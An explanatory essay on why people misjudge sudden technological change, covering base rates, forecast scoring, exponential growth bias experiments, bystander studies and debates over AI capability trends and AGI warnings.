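# Why people underestimate sudden technological change, and when to take warnings of it seriously

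## What makes a warning of rapid change hard to judge?

A warning of rapid change is a forecast that something now small, such as an outbreak or a new technology, will soon grow large enough to alter how most people live. Such warnings are common and most turn out wrong, so anyone who answers each one with "this will not change everything" is right nearly every time. That rule rarely fails, but its failures include some of the events that matter most, such as COVID-19. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that an expert who relies on such a rule could be replaced by a rock with the answer written on it. It is hard to identify the true warnings in advance without believing all the others too. An unlikely warning can still be worth acting on, just as it can make sense to insure a house that probably won't burn down.

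### Jumps, thresholds and growth that people notice late

People use "sudden" for at least three different things. One is a jump, where a quantity leaves its old trend altogether. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of such jumps in the history of technology, measures them in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new device takes it to 800 today, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump counts as 95 years.

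Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a change that nobody could have predicted from past progress, in this case the record of chemical explosives. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the strength of TNT by weight to twice its strength (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times its strength. A warning would have had to rest on the physics of fission, which was itself new.

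The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, looks like a jump too, since it was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. But aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range for sixteen years. Those gains appeared in the record for crossing the Atlantic all at once, when a plane could finally fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. The intercontinental missile of 1957 also crossed a threshold. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so the first one to do so was bound to beat every plane by a wide margin. Grace argues that someone who watched rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast the jump.

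In steady exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. It never jumps and need not cross a threshold, but for most of its history it is too small for anyone outside the field to care about. As with the missile, the measurements contain evidence before the event, though such evidence may not exist before a true jump.

True jumps in technological progress are rare. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. It chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this is roughly an upper bound on how often they occur.

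### Base rates and evidence

A *base rate* is how often claims of a given kind turn out true, or events of a given kind happen, ignoring the details of the present case. The past cases used to calculate it form the *reference class*, which can be hard to choose. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, Ryan Beck, a forecaster at the prediction platform Metaculus, gives an example from American inflation. Early in the pandemic, a forecaster could have noted that prices rose by more than 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, which gives a base rate of about 20%, or that they did so in none of the previous 30, which gives a base rate of zero. Beck quotes the logician John Venn, who wrote in 1876 that every event belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that a narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but soon runs out of cases. Beck advises comparing several classes and moving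 far from the base rate only when underlying conditions have changed dramatically. He admits that he stayed too close to the base rate himself and did not foresee the surge in inflation.

The details of a case enter the estimate through the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the warning is true than if it is false. The calculation is easiest in odds, because you multiply the base-rate odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose 1 warning in 100 is true, so the odds are 1 to 99, and the evidence for this one is 50 times more probable if it is true. The odds become 50 to 99, a probability of 50/149, or about 34%.

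If 100 of 10,000 warnings are true, and a certain kind of evidence accompanies half of the true warnings and 1% of the false ones, then it accompanies 50 true warnings and 99 false ones. A warning with this evidence is still more likely to be false than true, even though evidence 50 times as common among true warnings sounds overwhelming. But the evidence has raised the probability that the warning is true from 1% to about 34%, which few people would ignore in a matter of life and death.

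The probability that a warning is true depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of similar warnings that are true. The same evidence can give a probability of about 5% if 1 similar warning in 1,000 is true and 85% if 1 in 10 is. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the conclusion because they compare the warning with different sets of cases. The strengths of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if the pieces are independent, so ten news reports that all trace back to one laboratory count for little more than one report.

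The economist Paul Romer gives examples that illustrate two mistakes, ignoring a base rate and setting it to zero (Romer, in *Base-Rate Blindness*). A hiker in Colorado who glimpses a striped, horse-like animal may judge the stripes hundreds of times likelier on a zebra, but should still conclude that it was probably a horse or an ass, because the rarity of zebras in the Rockies outweighs that evidence. Romer also met a moose and her calf in hills where he had not seen one in sixty years. If he had set the base rate for moose at zero, no evidence could have changed his mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The fact that something has never happened can therefore justify a low base rate, but not a base rate of zero.

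### Why saying "no" scores so well

Warning can fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that does not happen. A *miss* is an event that nobody warned of, or one that happens after people dismissed the warnings. Some apparent false alarms are *self-defeating warnings*, which prompt a response that prevents the event, and this makes false alarms harder to count.

One of the oldest counts comes from John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, who in the spring of 1884 issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the results:

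| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) |
| Finley forecast none | 23 (misses) | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's warnings were still informative, even though most were false alarms. He forecast a tornado on 55% of the occasions when one came and on 2.6% of the occasions when none did, a likelihood ratio of about 21. His warnings raised the chance of a tornado fifteenfold, from a base rate of 1.8% to 28%. In the same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a fairer score, which amounts to subtracting the 2.6% from the 55%. Finley scores 0.52 on it, and someone who always forecasts no tornado scores zero.

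The base rate is easily lost in such calculations. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research body, lists 28 hits and 72 false alarms. Yet it explains one statistic as odds of roughly 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm. The 45 is actually the odds of a tornado after Finley forecast one, divided by the odds after he forecast none.

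Part of Finley's trouble was that he had to answer yes or no. A probability forecast instead gives the chance of the event, such as 30%. The *Brier score* for a set of these forecasts is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not.

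On Finley's data the man who always says "no", which is to say 0%, earns a Brier score of 0.018. Finley himself, if one reads his forecasts as 100% and 0%, earns 0.034, which is nearly twice as bad. But someone who treated each of his tornado forecasts as a 28% chance, and each of the others as 0.9%, would have earned 0.015 and beaten them both. (Those percentages come from hindsight, so the true advantage would have been somewhat smaller.)

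A forecaster whose warnings multiply the odds of a tornado by 21 scores only slightly better than one who always predicts no tornado. Over a short record, even that advantage can disappear. If tornadoes are as rare as in Finley's record and the occasions are independent, a run of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing no tornado, in which case constant denial gets a perfect score. The Brier score also penalises a 0% forecast for an event that happens as heavily as a 100% forecast for one that doesn't, regardless of the lives or money lost through each error. A good score on rare events is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a sceptic can tell a true warning from a false one.

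### Exponential growth and the logistic curve

*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant percentage in each period. The quantity then doubles at regular intervals, and the length of the interval is its *doubling time*. If a quantity now stands at N and has a doubling time of T, the time it takes to reach a level L is

time = T × log₂(L/N)

where log₂(L/N) is the number of doublings that separate N from L. An outbreak with 100 cases and a doubling time of three days reaches a million cases in 3 × log₂(10,000), or about 40 days. On day 20, halfway there, it has about 10,000 cases, one per cent of the total. On day 30 it has about 100,000.

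A modest disagreement about the growth rate often changes the predicted date more than a disagreement about how large a quantity must become before it counts as transformative. In the formula, the date moves by only three days if the dangerous level is two million cases rather than one million, but the wait doubles to 80 days if the doubling time is six days rather than three.

The formula is harder to apply to AI because the doubling time has to be estimated. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for software tasks that the system completes half the time. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months over 2019 to 2025. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would reach 16 hours after 2.8 more doublings, in spring 2027. But by February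 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, according to a forecaster's account, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The doubling time may have shortened, or the 12-hour estimate may be too high, since METR has few very long tasks to test on.

No growth of this kind lasts for ever. The usual model of how it ends is the *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears a limit. Its equation, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain, is that of exponential growth with a brake:

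growth per unit of time = k × y × (1 − y/K)

Here y is the quantity, k is its initial growth rate, and K is the ceiling. While y is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1, so the ceiling barely slows growth. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double every period.

| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
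| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 6,210 |

After six doublings, the lower logistic curve is 6% below the exponential and the higher one is less than 1% below it. Ordinary measurement error would hide both gaps. Eight doubling periods later, the exponential is about 17 times as high as the lower logistic curve.

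More careful curve-fitting does not solve this problem. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, generated points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added a little noise and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software failed to produce an estimate when the points came only from the early part of the curve, or even when they ran up to its inflection point (the midpoint, where growth starts to slow). When the points reached some way past the midpoint, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. Adding more early points did not help where the fit had failed. Sandberg and colleagues describe a still harder case, a curve on which nothing restrains growth until it reaches half the ceiling. Up to that point the curve is purely exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements of that part would not show where growth will stop.

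A visible bend in a growth curve doesn't settle whether growth is about to end. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) used a model of an epidemic under lockdown to show that the curve can also bend because growth is passing from a fast exponential to a slower one. Even with error-free data, the possible courses of the epidemic varied widely.

Early data support neither a forecast that exponential growth will continue forever nor a forecast that an S-curve is about to flatten. Sandberg and colleagues found that logistic forecasts tend to put the inflection point close to the present, whenever they are made. For example, forecasters have been predicting an imminent peak in world oil production for decades while production rose.

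The same dispute has arisen over METR's figures. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to them and placed the inflection point in June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. They argued that the apparent exponential was two successive S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for the "reasoning" training that companies added from late 2024, and that growth would flatten without another breakthrough. They granted that the data alone could not rule out either view. The next model exceeded their curve, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts. METR's series ran until May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated it with better statistical methods in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and did not challenge the exponential growth, but they found that raising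 the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples on the chart do not represent equal gains in ability.

Knowledge of the process behind a trend can show where its ceiling is. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people are susceptible can estimate where an outbreak must slow, and an engineer can work out the top speed of a type of jet engine before anyone reaches it. The useful things to know about a growing quantity are its *fundamentals*: the measured growth rate, the mechanism that drives the growth, the limits it will meet and the forces that could slow it.

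When the mechanism behind a trend is unclear, Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Dating rapid AI progress from 2019 gives another seven years, and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. But the answer depends on the choice of starting date, much as it depends on the choice of class in Venn's problem. Counting from the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, as Ge and colleagues' account would suggest, puts the chance of an end within two years above one half.

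## Why do people underestimate exponential growth?

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by treating it as closer to linear than it is. An outbreak of 100 cases that doubles every three days will double ten times in 30 days and reach 102,400 cases. Someone who assumes it will keep adding 100 cases every three days, as it did in the first three, expects 1,100. Most people who answer such questions by intuition guess too low, though the size of the error depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

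### The early experiments and the shrunken exponent

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the bias. They gave people the first values of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, illustrate the task with an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. If the trend continues, the index reaches 22,026 in 1980.

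People answered as if they had noticed the growth but registered only a fraction of it. Where the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, theirs multiplied by α × e^(βb). Here β is the fraction of the growth rate that registers, and α is a personal factor, usually 1 or slightly more. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, those values turn the 22,026 into about 400 and 180. Simply adding the last year's increase of 93 five more times would give 613, so "people think linearly" is, if anything, a generous description. (The personal factor matters, though. An α of 1.1 lifts the 400 to 650.)

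The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman use a simpler version without α. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, write it in a form equivalent to

perceived value = N × (1 + r)^(β × t)

where N is the starting value, r the growth rate per period and t the number of periods. A person with β = 1 is accurate. A person with β = ½ halves the exponent, so the ten doublings of the outbreak become five and the guess is 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200. This amounts to mistaking a doubling time of three days for one of six.

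Levy and Tasoff, two other economists, model belief as a weighted average of the exponential and linear answers, so "half biased" means something very different in their model than in the previous one. With equal weights, the guess for day 30 is 51,750, far closer to the truth than 3,200. Their model gives 3,200 only when the exponential answer has a weight of about 2%.

Researchers also disagree about whether people think in exponentials at all. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that people fit a polynomial, such as a quadratic curve, and that this explained the data better than a shrunken exponent. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended the shrunken exponent but granted that the mental process was less clear than the underestimation itself. The table applies these ideas to the outbreak of 100 cases.

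| Method | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,200 | 102,400 | 3,276,800 |
| Half the exponent | 566 | 3,200 | 18,102 |
| Quadratic through the counts for days 0, 3 and 6 | 1,600 | 5,600 | 12,100 |
| Straight line | 600 | 1,100 | 1,600 |

The straight line and the halved exponent give almost the same answer on day 15, so they are hard to tell apart in an experiment that asks people to forecast only a short time ahead. Which wrong method people use hardly matters for someone deciding whether to worry about the outbreak, because all three miss the correct figure for day 30 by a factor of 18 or more.

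Timmers and Wagenaar found evidence against the idea that people extrapolate in a straight line. They gave 35 students in Utrecht shrinking series of numbers, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which should reach 3 five years later. Linear extrapolation would take that series far below zero. The students did much better than this, and much better than people do on rising series. Among those who had to predict a value, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter were roughly right. Ordinary rising statistics can also be presented as falling ones, such as the amount of petrol a dollar buys instead of the price of petrol, and people may find the falling figure easier to extend.

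*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) found that people do not extrapolate exponential growth any better when they are given more data. Cook later reached a similar conclusion about curve-fitting software given more early points, but the software failed for a different reason. It could not locate the ceiling of a logistic curve, whereas people misjudge growth that has no ceiling.

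### Guesses about the coronavirus

During the pandemic, psychologists could ask people about exponential growth that affected their own lives. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, when known US cases were doubling about every three days.

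They began by asking people how many cases there had been on each of five days, from 17 to 21 March. The average guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and formed nearly a straight line. Respondents underestimated the growth over the five days by 45.7%. Conservatives' guesses rose more slowly than liberals' but were higher for the early days, so conservatives did not simply believe that there were fewer cases. Since the days had already passed, the task tested people's memory of the news as well as their sense of growth, and someone who had missed the latest figures would also have underestimated the growth.

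Lammers and colleagues then tried to correct the error. They asked new respondents to estimate US case numbers for 17 to 23 March, but first told a randomly chosen group that many people wrongly assume steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upward more steeply, though still not steeply enough, and they supported social distancing more than the other respondents did.

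In the last study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Some had to work up to the answer in three-day steps, so they could reach it by repeated doubling. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who answered in one step, and they too were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

Participants were assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions probably caused the change in opinion. The evidence is only moderate, because differences in support this large would turn up about one time in fifty even if the instructions had no effect (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024). It is less certain that the instructions worked by giving people a better grasp of exponential growth. Lammers and colleagues calculate that the higher estimates account statistically for the higher support in the last study,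 but they randomised the instructions and not the estimates. Writing down rising case numbers might also raise support by frightening people, and respondents who have just read that most people underestimate the virus can guess what the researchers would like to hear.

### Growth rates, doubling times and graphs

In the same month, while Swiss schools and most shops were closed, Schonger and Sele asked 459 university students outside the sciences about a hypothetical outbreak in a country with 974 cases (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Some students read that cases grow by 26% a day and others, equivalently, that they double every three days. Measures such as hand-washing and distancing would slow this to 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days. The students had to answer without a calculator.

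| Question | Correct answer | Growth rate given: median answer (share of students who guessed too low) | Doubling time given: median answer (share of students who guessed too low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 (90% of students) | 256,000 (67% of students) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65% of students) | 15,000 (41% of students) |
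| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94% of students) | 82,000 (87% of students) |

Doubling times misled the students much less than growth rates did. Solving Stango and Zinman's formula for β using the median answers gives about 0.39 for the fast outbreak with the growth rate and 0.80 with the doubling time. For the slow outbreak, β is 0.63 with the growth rate and 1.05, a slight overestimate, with the doubling time. So β varies with the speed of the growth and how it is described, rather than being a fixed property of a person's mind. Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, so something growing 9% a day doubles in about eight days.

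The students did worst at estimating how many cases slowing the outbreak would prevent, which is the question a government faces. The right answer is the difference between the fast and slow case counts, but most of the students who were asked this question first gave a smaller number than their own later answers implied. People who disagree about a trend in technology usually disagree about how fast it will grow, not whether it will grow, and these students underestimated the effect of a difference in speed most.

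Schonger and Sele also asked students about time instead of cases: how long it would take for a million people to be infected, and how many days the measures would gain. For the fast outbreak, the median answer was 30 days, which is exactly right, whether students were given the growth rate or the doubling time. The measures would gain about 50 days, and the median answers were 60 with the growth rate and 50 with the doubling time. Anyone who believed in linear growth, at 26% of the original 974 cases each day, would have put the millionth case more than ten years away, so hardly anyone can have reasoned that way. Part of the improvement may come from a hint in the wording, because mentioning a million cases suggests that the number is worth thinking about, which students had to discover for themselves in the other versions.

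The scale of a graph also affects how much people underestimate exponential growth. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 10 to 100 takes as much space as 100 to 1,000 and exponential growth becomes a straight line. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest-growing virus, which spread at an average of 31% a day, predictions from logarithmic graphs were close to correct, while those from ordinary graphs were too low. For faster viruses, people underestimated on both kinds of graph. They did worst with an ordinary axis that ran to 10,000 when the outbreak was still below 1,000. News charts create the same conditions when they plot a country at the start of an outbreak beside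 one that is weeks ahead, because the early curve lies almost flat along the bottom.

Many people, however, cannot read a logarithmic axis. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave 95 Lithuanian students of languages or computer science a chart of disease cases in three countries. When asked to read a value from the chart, 86% were right with the ordinary axis and 42% with the logarithmic one, where the value lay about halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 and many answered 500 instead of 300. The logarithmic axis worked better when students were asked which of two other countries a growing outbreak would come to resemble, with 96% answering correctly, compared with 60% for the ordinary axis. When students estimated future case numbers, they guessed too low from the ordinary graph and too high from the logarithmic one. The computer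 science students did no better than the language students at first, but they gained more from a short lesson given to both groups.

Knowing about the bias is not enough to remove it. Of the Swiss students who estimated case numbers, 83% of those given the growth rate and 91% of those given the doubling time thought that most other participants had guessed too low, though people can easily believe this of others and exempt themselves. According to *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer, a calculator is only a partial remedy because it fixes the arithmetic but not any misunderstanding of the problem. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* found a strong bias even in people who had just finished school. It recommends that politicians stop repeating the word "exponential" and give the expected number of cases after one, two, three and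 four weeks.

### Does the bias change what people do?

The best evidence on behaviour comes from household finance, where compound interest makes debts and savings grow exponentially. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found that households with a stronger bias borrow more, save less and prefer shorter loans, even after allowing for many other differences. They inferred the bias from a survey that asked people to work out a loan's interest rate from its repayments. Most people's answers were too low.

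That is a correlation, and households that do badly on such a quiz may differ in ways that no survey records. A study of American disclosure rules gives stronger evidence of a causal effect. Stango and Zinman compared loans that the same household had taken from different lenders, some of which faced stricter enforcement of the duty to state the interest rate. Fixed differences between households therefore cannot explain their results, which suggest that enforced disclosure stops lenders from profiting from the bias. Lenders could hardly profit from it if it had no effect on borrowers' choices. Schonger and Sele also cite a retirement savings experiment, in which researchers varied the projections that savers received, as evidence that the misperception itself alters behaviour.

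The evidence is thinner for epidemics. Lammers and colleagues changed what people said they supported but did not record whether anyone stayed at home. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) describe a planned review in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. By February 2022, they had searched five databases and found only about a dozen suitable studies, whose methods varied too much for the results to be combined statistically. It is reasonable to believe that the bias made some people slower to accept restrictions in 2020, but nobody has shown how much of the delay it explains.

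### Real growth levels off

The main reason to be cautious about extrapolating a real trend is that it may slow down, and laboratory tasks usually rule this out. Timmers and Wagenaar told their subjects to suppose that nothing would stop the growth. But outbreaks run out of people to infect and products run out of buyers, and Schonger and Sele accept that a logistic curve may be the better model in the long run. If the outbreak of 100 cases could never exceed 10,000, it would reach about 9,100 by day 30 on a logistic curve. Someone who halves the exponent and answers 3,200 would then be too low by a factor of about three, while someone who correctly computes ten doublings would be too high by a factor of eleven.

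A low guess about a real process may be a sensible judgement that growth will slow, and some participants in the pandemic studies may have been thinking of the real epidemic rather than the calculation they were given. But this can't explain all the low guesses, because Hutzler and colleagues built a gradual slowdown into their imaginary outbreaks, to match the real one, and people still guessed too low. It is also hard to explain the wording effects this way, since growing by 26% a day and doubling every three days describe the same growth.

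### How far this explains misjudged technology

People watching a new technology seldom have clean data and a stated growth rate, so they must first notice that the growth is exponential. Schonger and Sele think people often miss it because they wrongly believe that exponential growth is always fast. A technology that doubles every two years from a tiny base looks slow for a long time, so someone with this belief won't recognize its growth as exponential. This explanation fits casual observers fairly well, but it fits professional forecasters less well because they can put a growth rate in a spreadsheet and have more trouble judging whether it will last.

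Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, made a subtler version of the mistake in his 2025 forecasts of AI progress, which were bolder than most but still too slow. Reviewing them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he admits that he had not fully appreciated how scores on AI tests move when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is then the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been thinking of it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. The error grows quickly, since three steps of two points take a score from 10% to 16%, while three doublings take it to 80%.

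A fourth doubling would take it to 160%, which is impossible, so Todd's rule holds only while scores are low. One fix is to double the odds of a correct answer instead of the score. From 2%, the next score is still about 4%. From 10%, the next scores are about 18%, 31% and 47%, and later gains shrink as the score nears 100%. The scores again follow a logistic curve, and a forecaster who adds two points at a time will still badly underestimate growth in the middle of it.

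Todd gives more weight to a different reason for his slow forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would continue at the faster rate or return to the old one, so he often forecast something halfway between. The faster trend continued. Better arithmetic would have fixed his misreading of the test scores, but not his uncertainty about which trend to extend. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his later forecasts were more accurate.

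## Why do people who see the evidence still wait?

Someone can correctly calculate how fast an outbreak will grow, believe the result, and still not buy any extra food. One reason is doubt that the growth will last. People also check how others are reacting before they act on a danger, and those whose job is to raise the alarm often face a greater penalty for a false alarm than for staying silent. Experiments support the claim about watching others fairly well, but the claim about professional penalties rests mostly on argument and anecdote.

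### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes they began releasing white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. Some students were alone, some sat with two other students who knew no more than they did, and some sat with two actors told to show no concern.

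| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| One student and two unconcerned actors | 10% of students |
| Three students | someone in 3 of the 8 groups |

If each student in a group of three had the same 25% chance of not reporting the smoke as a student alone, all three would fail to report it less than 2% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). Someone should therefore have reported it in about 98% of the groups, but someone did in only 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but luck can't plausibly explain a gap that wide.

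What held them back is harder to say. Latané and Darley, quoted in Grace's *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), reported that the students who stayed had all decided there was no fire. They thought the smoke was steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog. Two, in different groups, thought it was a truth gas that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and this didn't bother them. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

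The students may have taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless, which is roughly what Latané and Darley believed. Or they may have been afraid of looking frightened and talked themselves out of believing they were in danger. Both can happen at once, since each student may try to look calm while glancing at companions who are doing the same. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Other people's calm is evidence of safety only if they would look less calm in a real fire, and people who are copying one another might not.

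In a companion experiment, students heard a fellow participant apparently having a seizure in another room. Everyone who believed they were the only listener tried to help, 85% of them before the seizure ended. Among those who believed four others were also listening, 31% had tried to help by then. The usual explanation is that each person leaves the job to somebody else. Calm faces and the fear of being watched don't explain much here, because the students couldn't see how the other listeners reacted.

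People seem more willing to intervene outside the laboratory. Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied CCTV recordings of 219 public fights in Dutch, South African and British cities, and found that at least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten. But a fight is easy to recognize, and only one person in the crowd has to step in, so most of the others may still have done nothing. Early news of an outbreak is more like the smoke in the laboratory because people can disagree about what it means, and one household that prepares does little to protect the rest.

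### Waiting for permission

In late February 2020 the blogger Jacob Falkovich used the smoke-filled room to explain why so few Americans were preparing for COVID-19. He thought that poor intuition about exponential growth was partly to blame, but that the wish not to look odd was stronger. The worst thing that could happen to his readers, he wrote with some irony, was for others to see them doing something about the virus before anyone had given them permission. So he gave them permission. He had stocked a month of necessities, sold a tenth of his shares and held off booking flights for April, and anyone who felt silly doing the same could point to him. (Share prices had already fallen sharply that week, so he was ahead of most households but not of every investor.)

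One reader said that basic preparation was obviously correct, and that anyone who did it would very probably look foolish in six months. Both can be true. A month's supply of dry food and disinfectant wipes cost about $100, which was worth spending even if disaster was unlikely, but people tend to judge a precaution by whether the disaster came.

Another reader, in Australia, had assumed there was no need to worry while the markets were calm, but began stocking up after reading the post. This fits Falkovich's theory, but the post also contained case numbers and death rates, so the reader may simply have been better informed. Falkovich credited his own reaction to the rationalist community, a movement of people who try to reason better, and called reacting to smoke a learnable skill. A third reader suspected that the community had helped mainly by providing company. In Solomon Asch's conformity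 experiments, people facing a group that gave an obviously wrong answer found it easier to give the right one if just one other person did. If that reader was right, the people who prepared early were also taking their cue from those around them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* applied the same experiment to AI in 2017. He argues that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, because nearly all alarms are false. Yet people hesitate when they see smoke and walk out when an alarm rings. If they hesitated because a fire seemed unlikely, they would hesitate more when they heard the alarm. He concludes that an alarm works by creating *common knowledge*: everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

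Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Yudkowsky thinks that people who say it is too early to prepare for AGI are in effect waiting for an alarm that will never ring. Even inventors often cannot tell that they are close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Researchers at the frontier also work on things that are barely possible, so the work feels hard even when the goal is near.

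Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years off. If an expert is about as likely to say "I can't see how to do this" two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the remark should barely change anyone's estimate of when the breakthrough will come. But two famous misjudgements can't establish how often experts are this wrong, and an argument that nobody can see AGI coming gives no reason to think it is near.

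He also tells of a conference panel at which prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60%. A result of about 70% appeared soon afterwards, so that forecast had not yet failed when he wrote. He argues that the panel was sure about the coming decades but unsure about the next two years, which suggests that its members had been saying what was expected of a sober scientist. This is one man's recollection of one panel, but anyone can ask a confident forecaster the same question.

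Yudkowsky concludes that people must act without an alarm or else act when "it's too late to help much", a phrase from his essay reprinted in the *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. His prediction that no milestone would settle the matter has held up well. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent. AI systems have since managed all of them, and no general agreement followed.

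### Do people need an alarm?

Grace accepts that embarrassment slows people down, but she thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about alarms, including actual fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing, and the people who sat with actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to. When a Woolworths store burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some diners had apparently wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. Grace is unsure how well supported that explanation is. None of this is a controlled comparison, but it does show that people can keep following the group even when an alarm is ringing.

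She suspects that when fire alarms get people to leave, the reasons are mostly mundane. Alarms wake people who are asleep, and the noise is unbearable. In a school or a dormitory, someone in authority will make trouble for anyone who stays. An alarm also gives cautious people a reason to leave other than their own fear. These effects can build gradually, without everyone changing their minds at once. She argues that concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA grew this way, as a few worried scientists investigated and gradually persuaded others.

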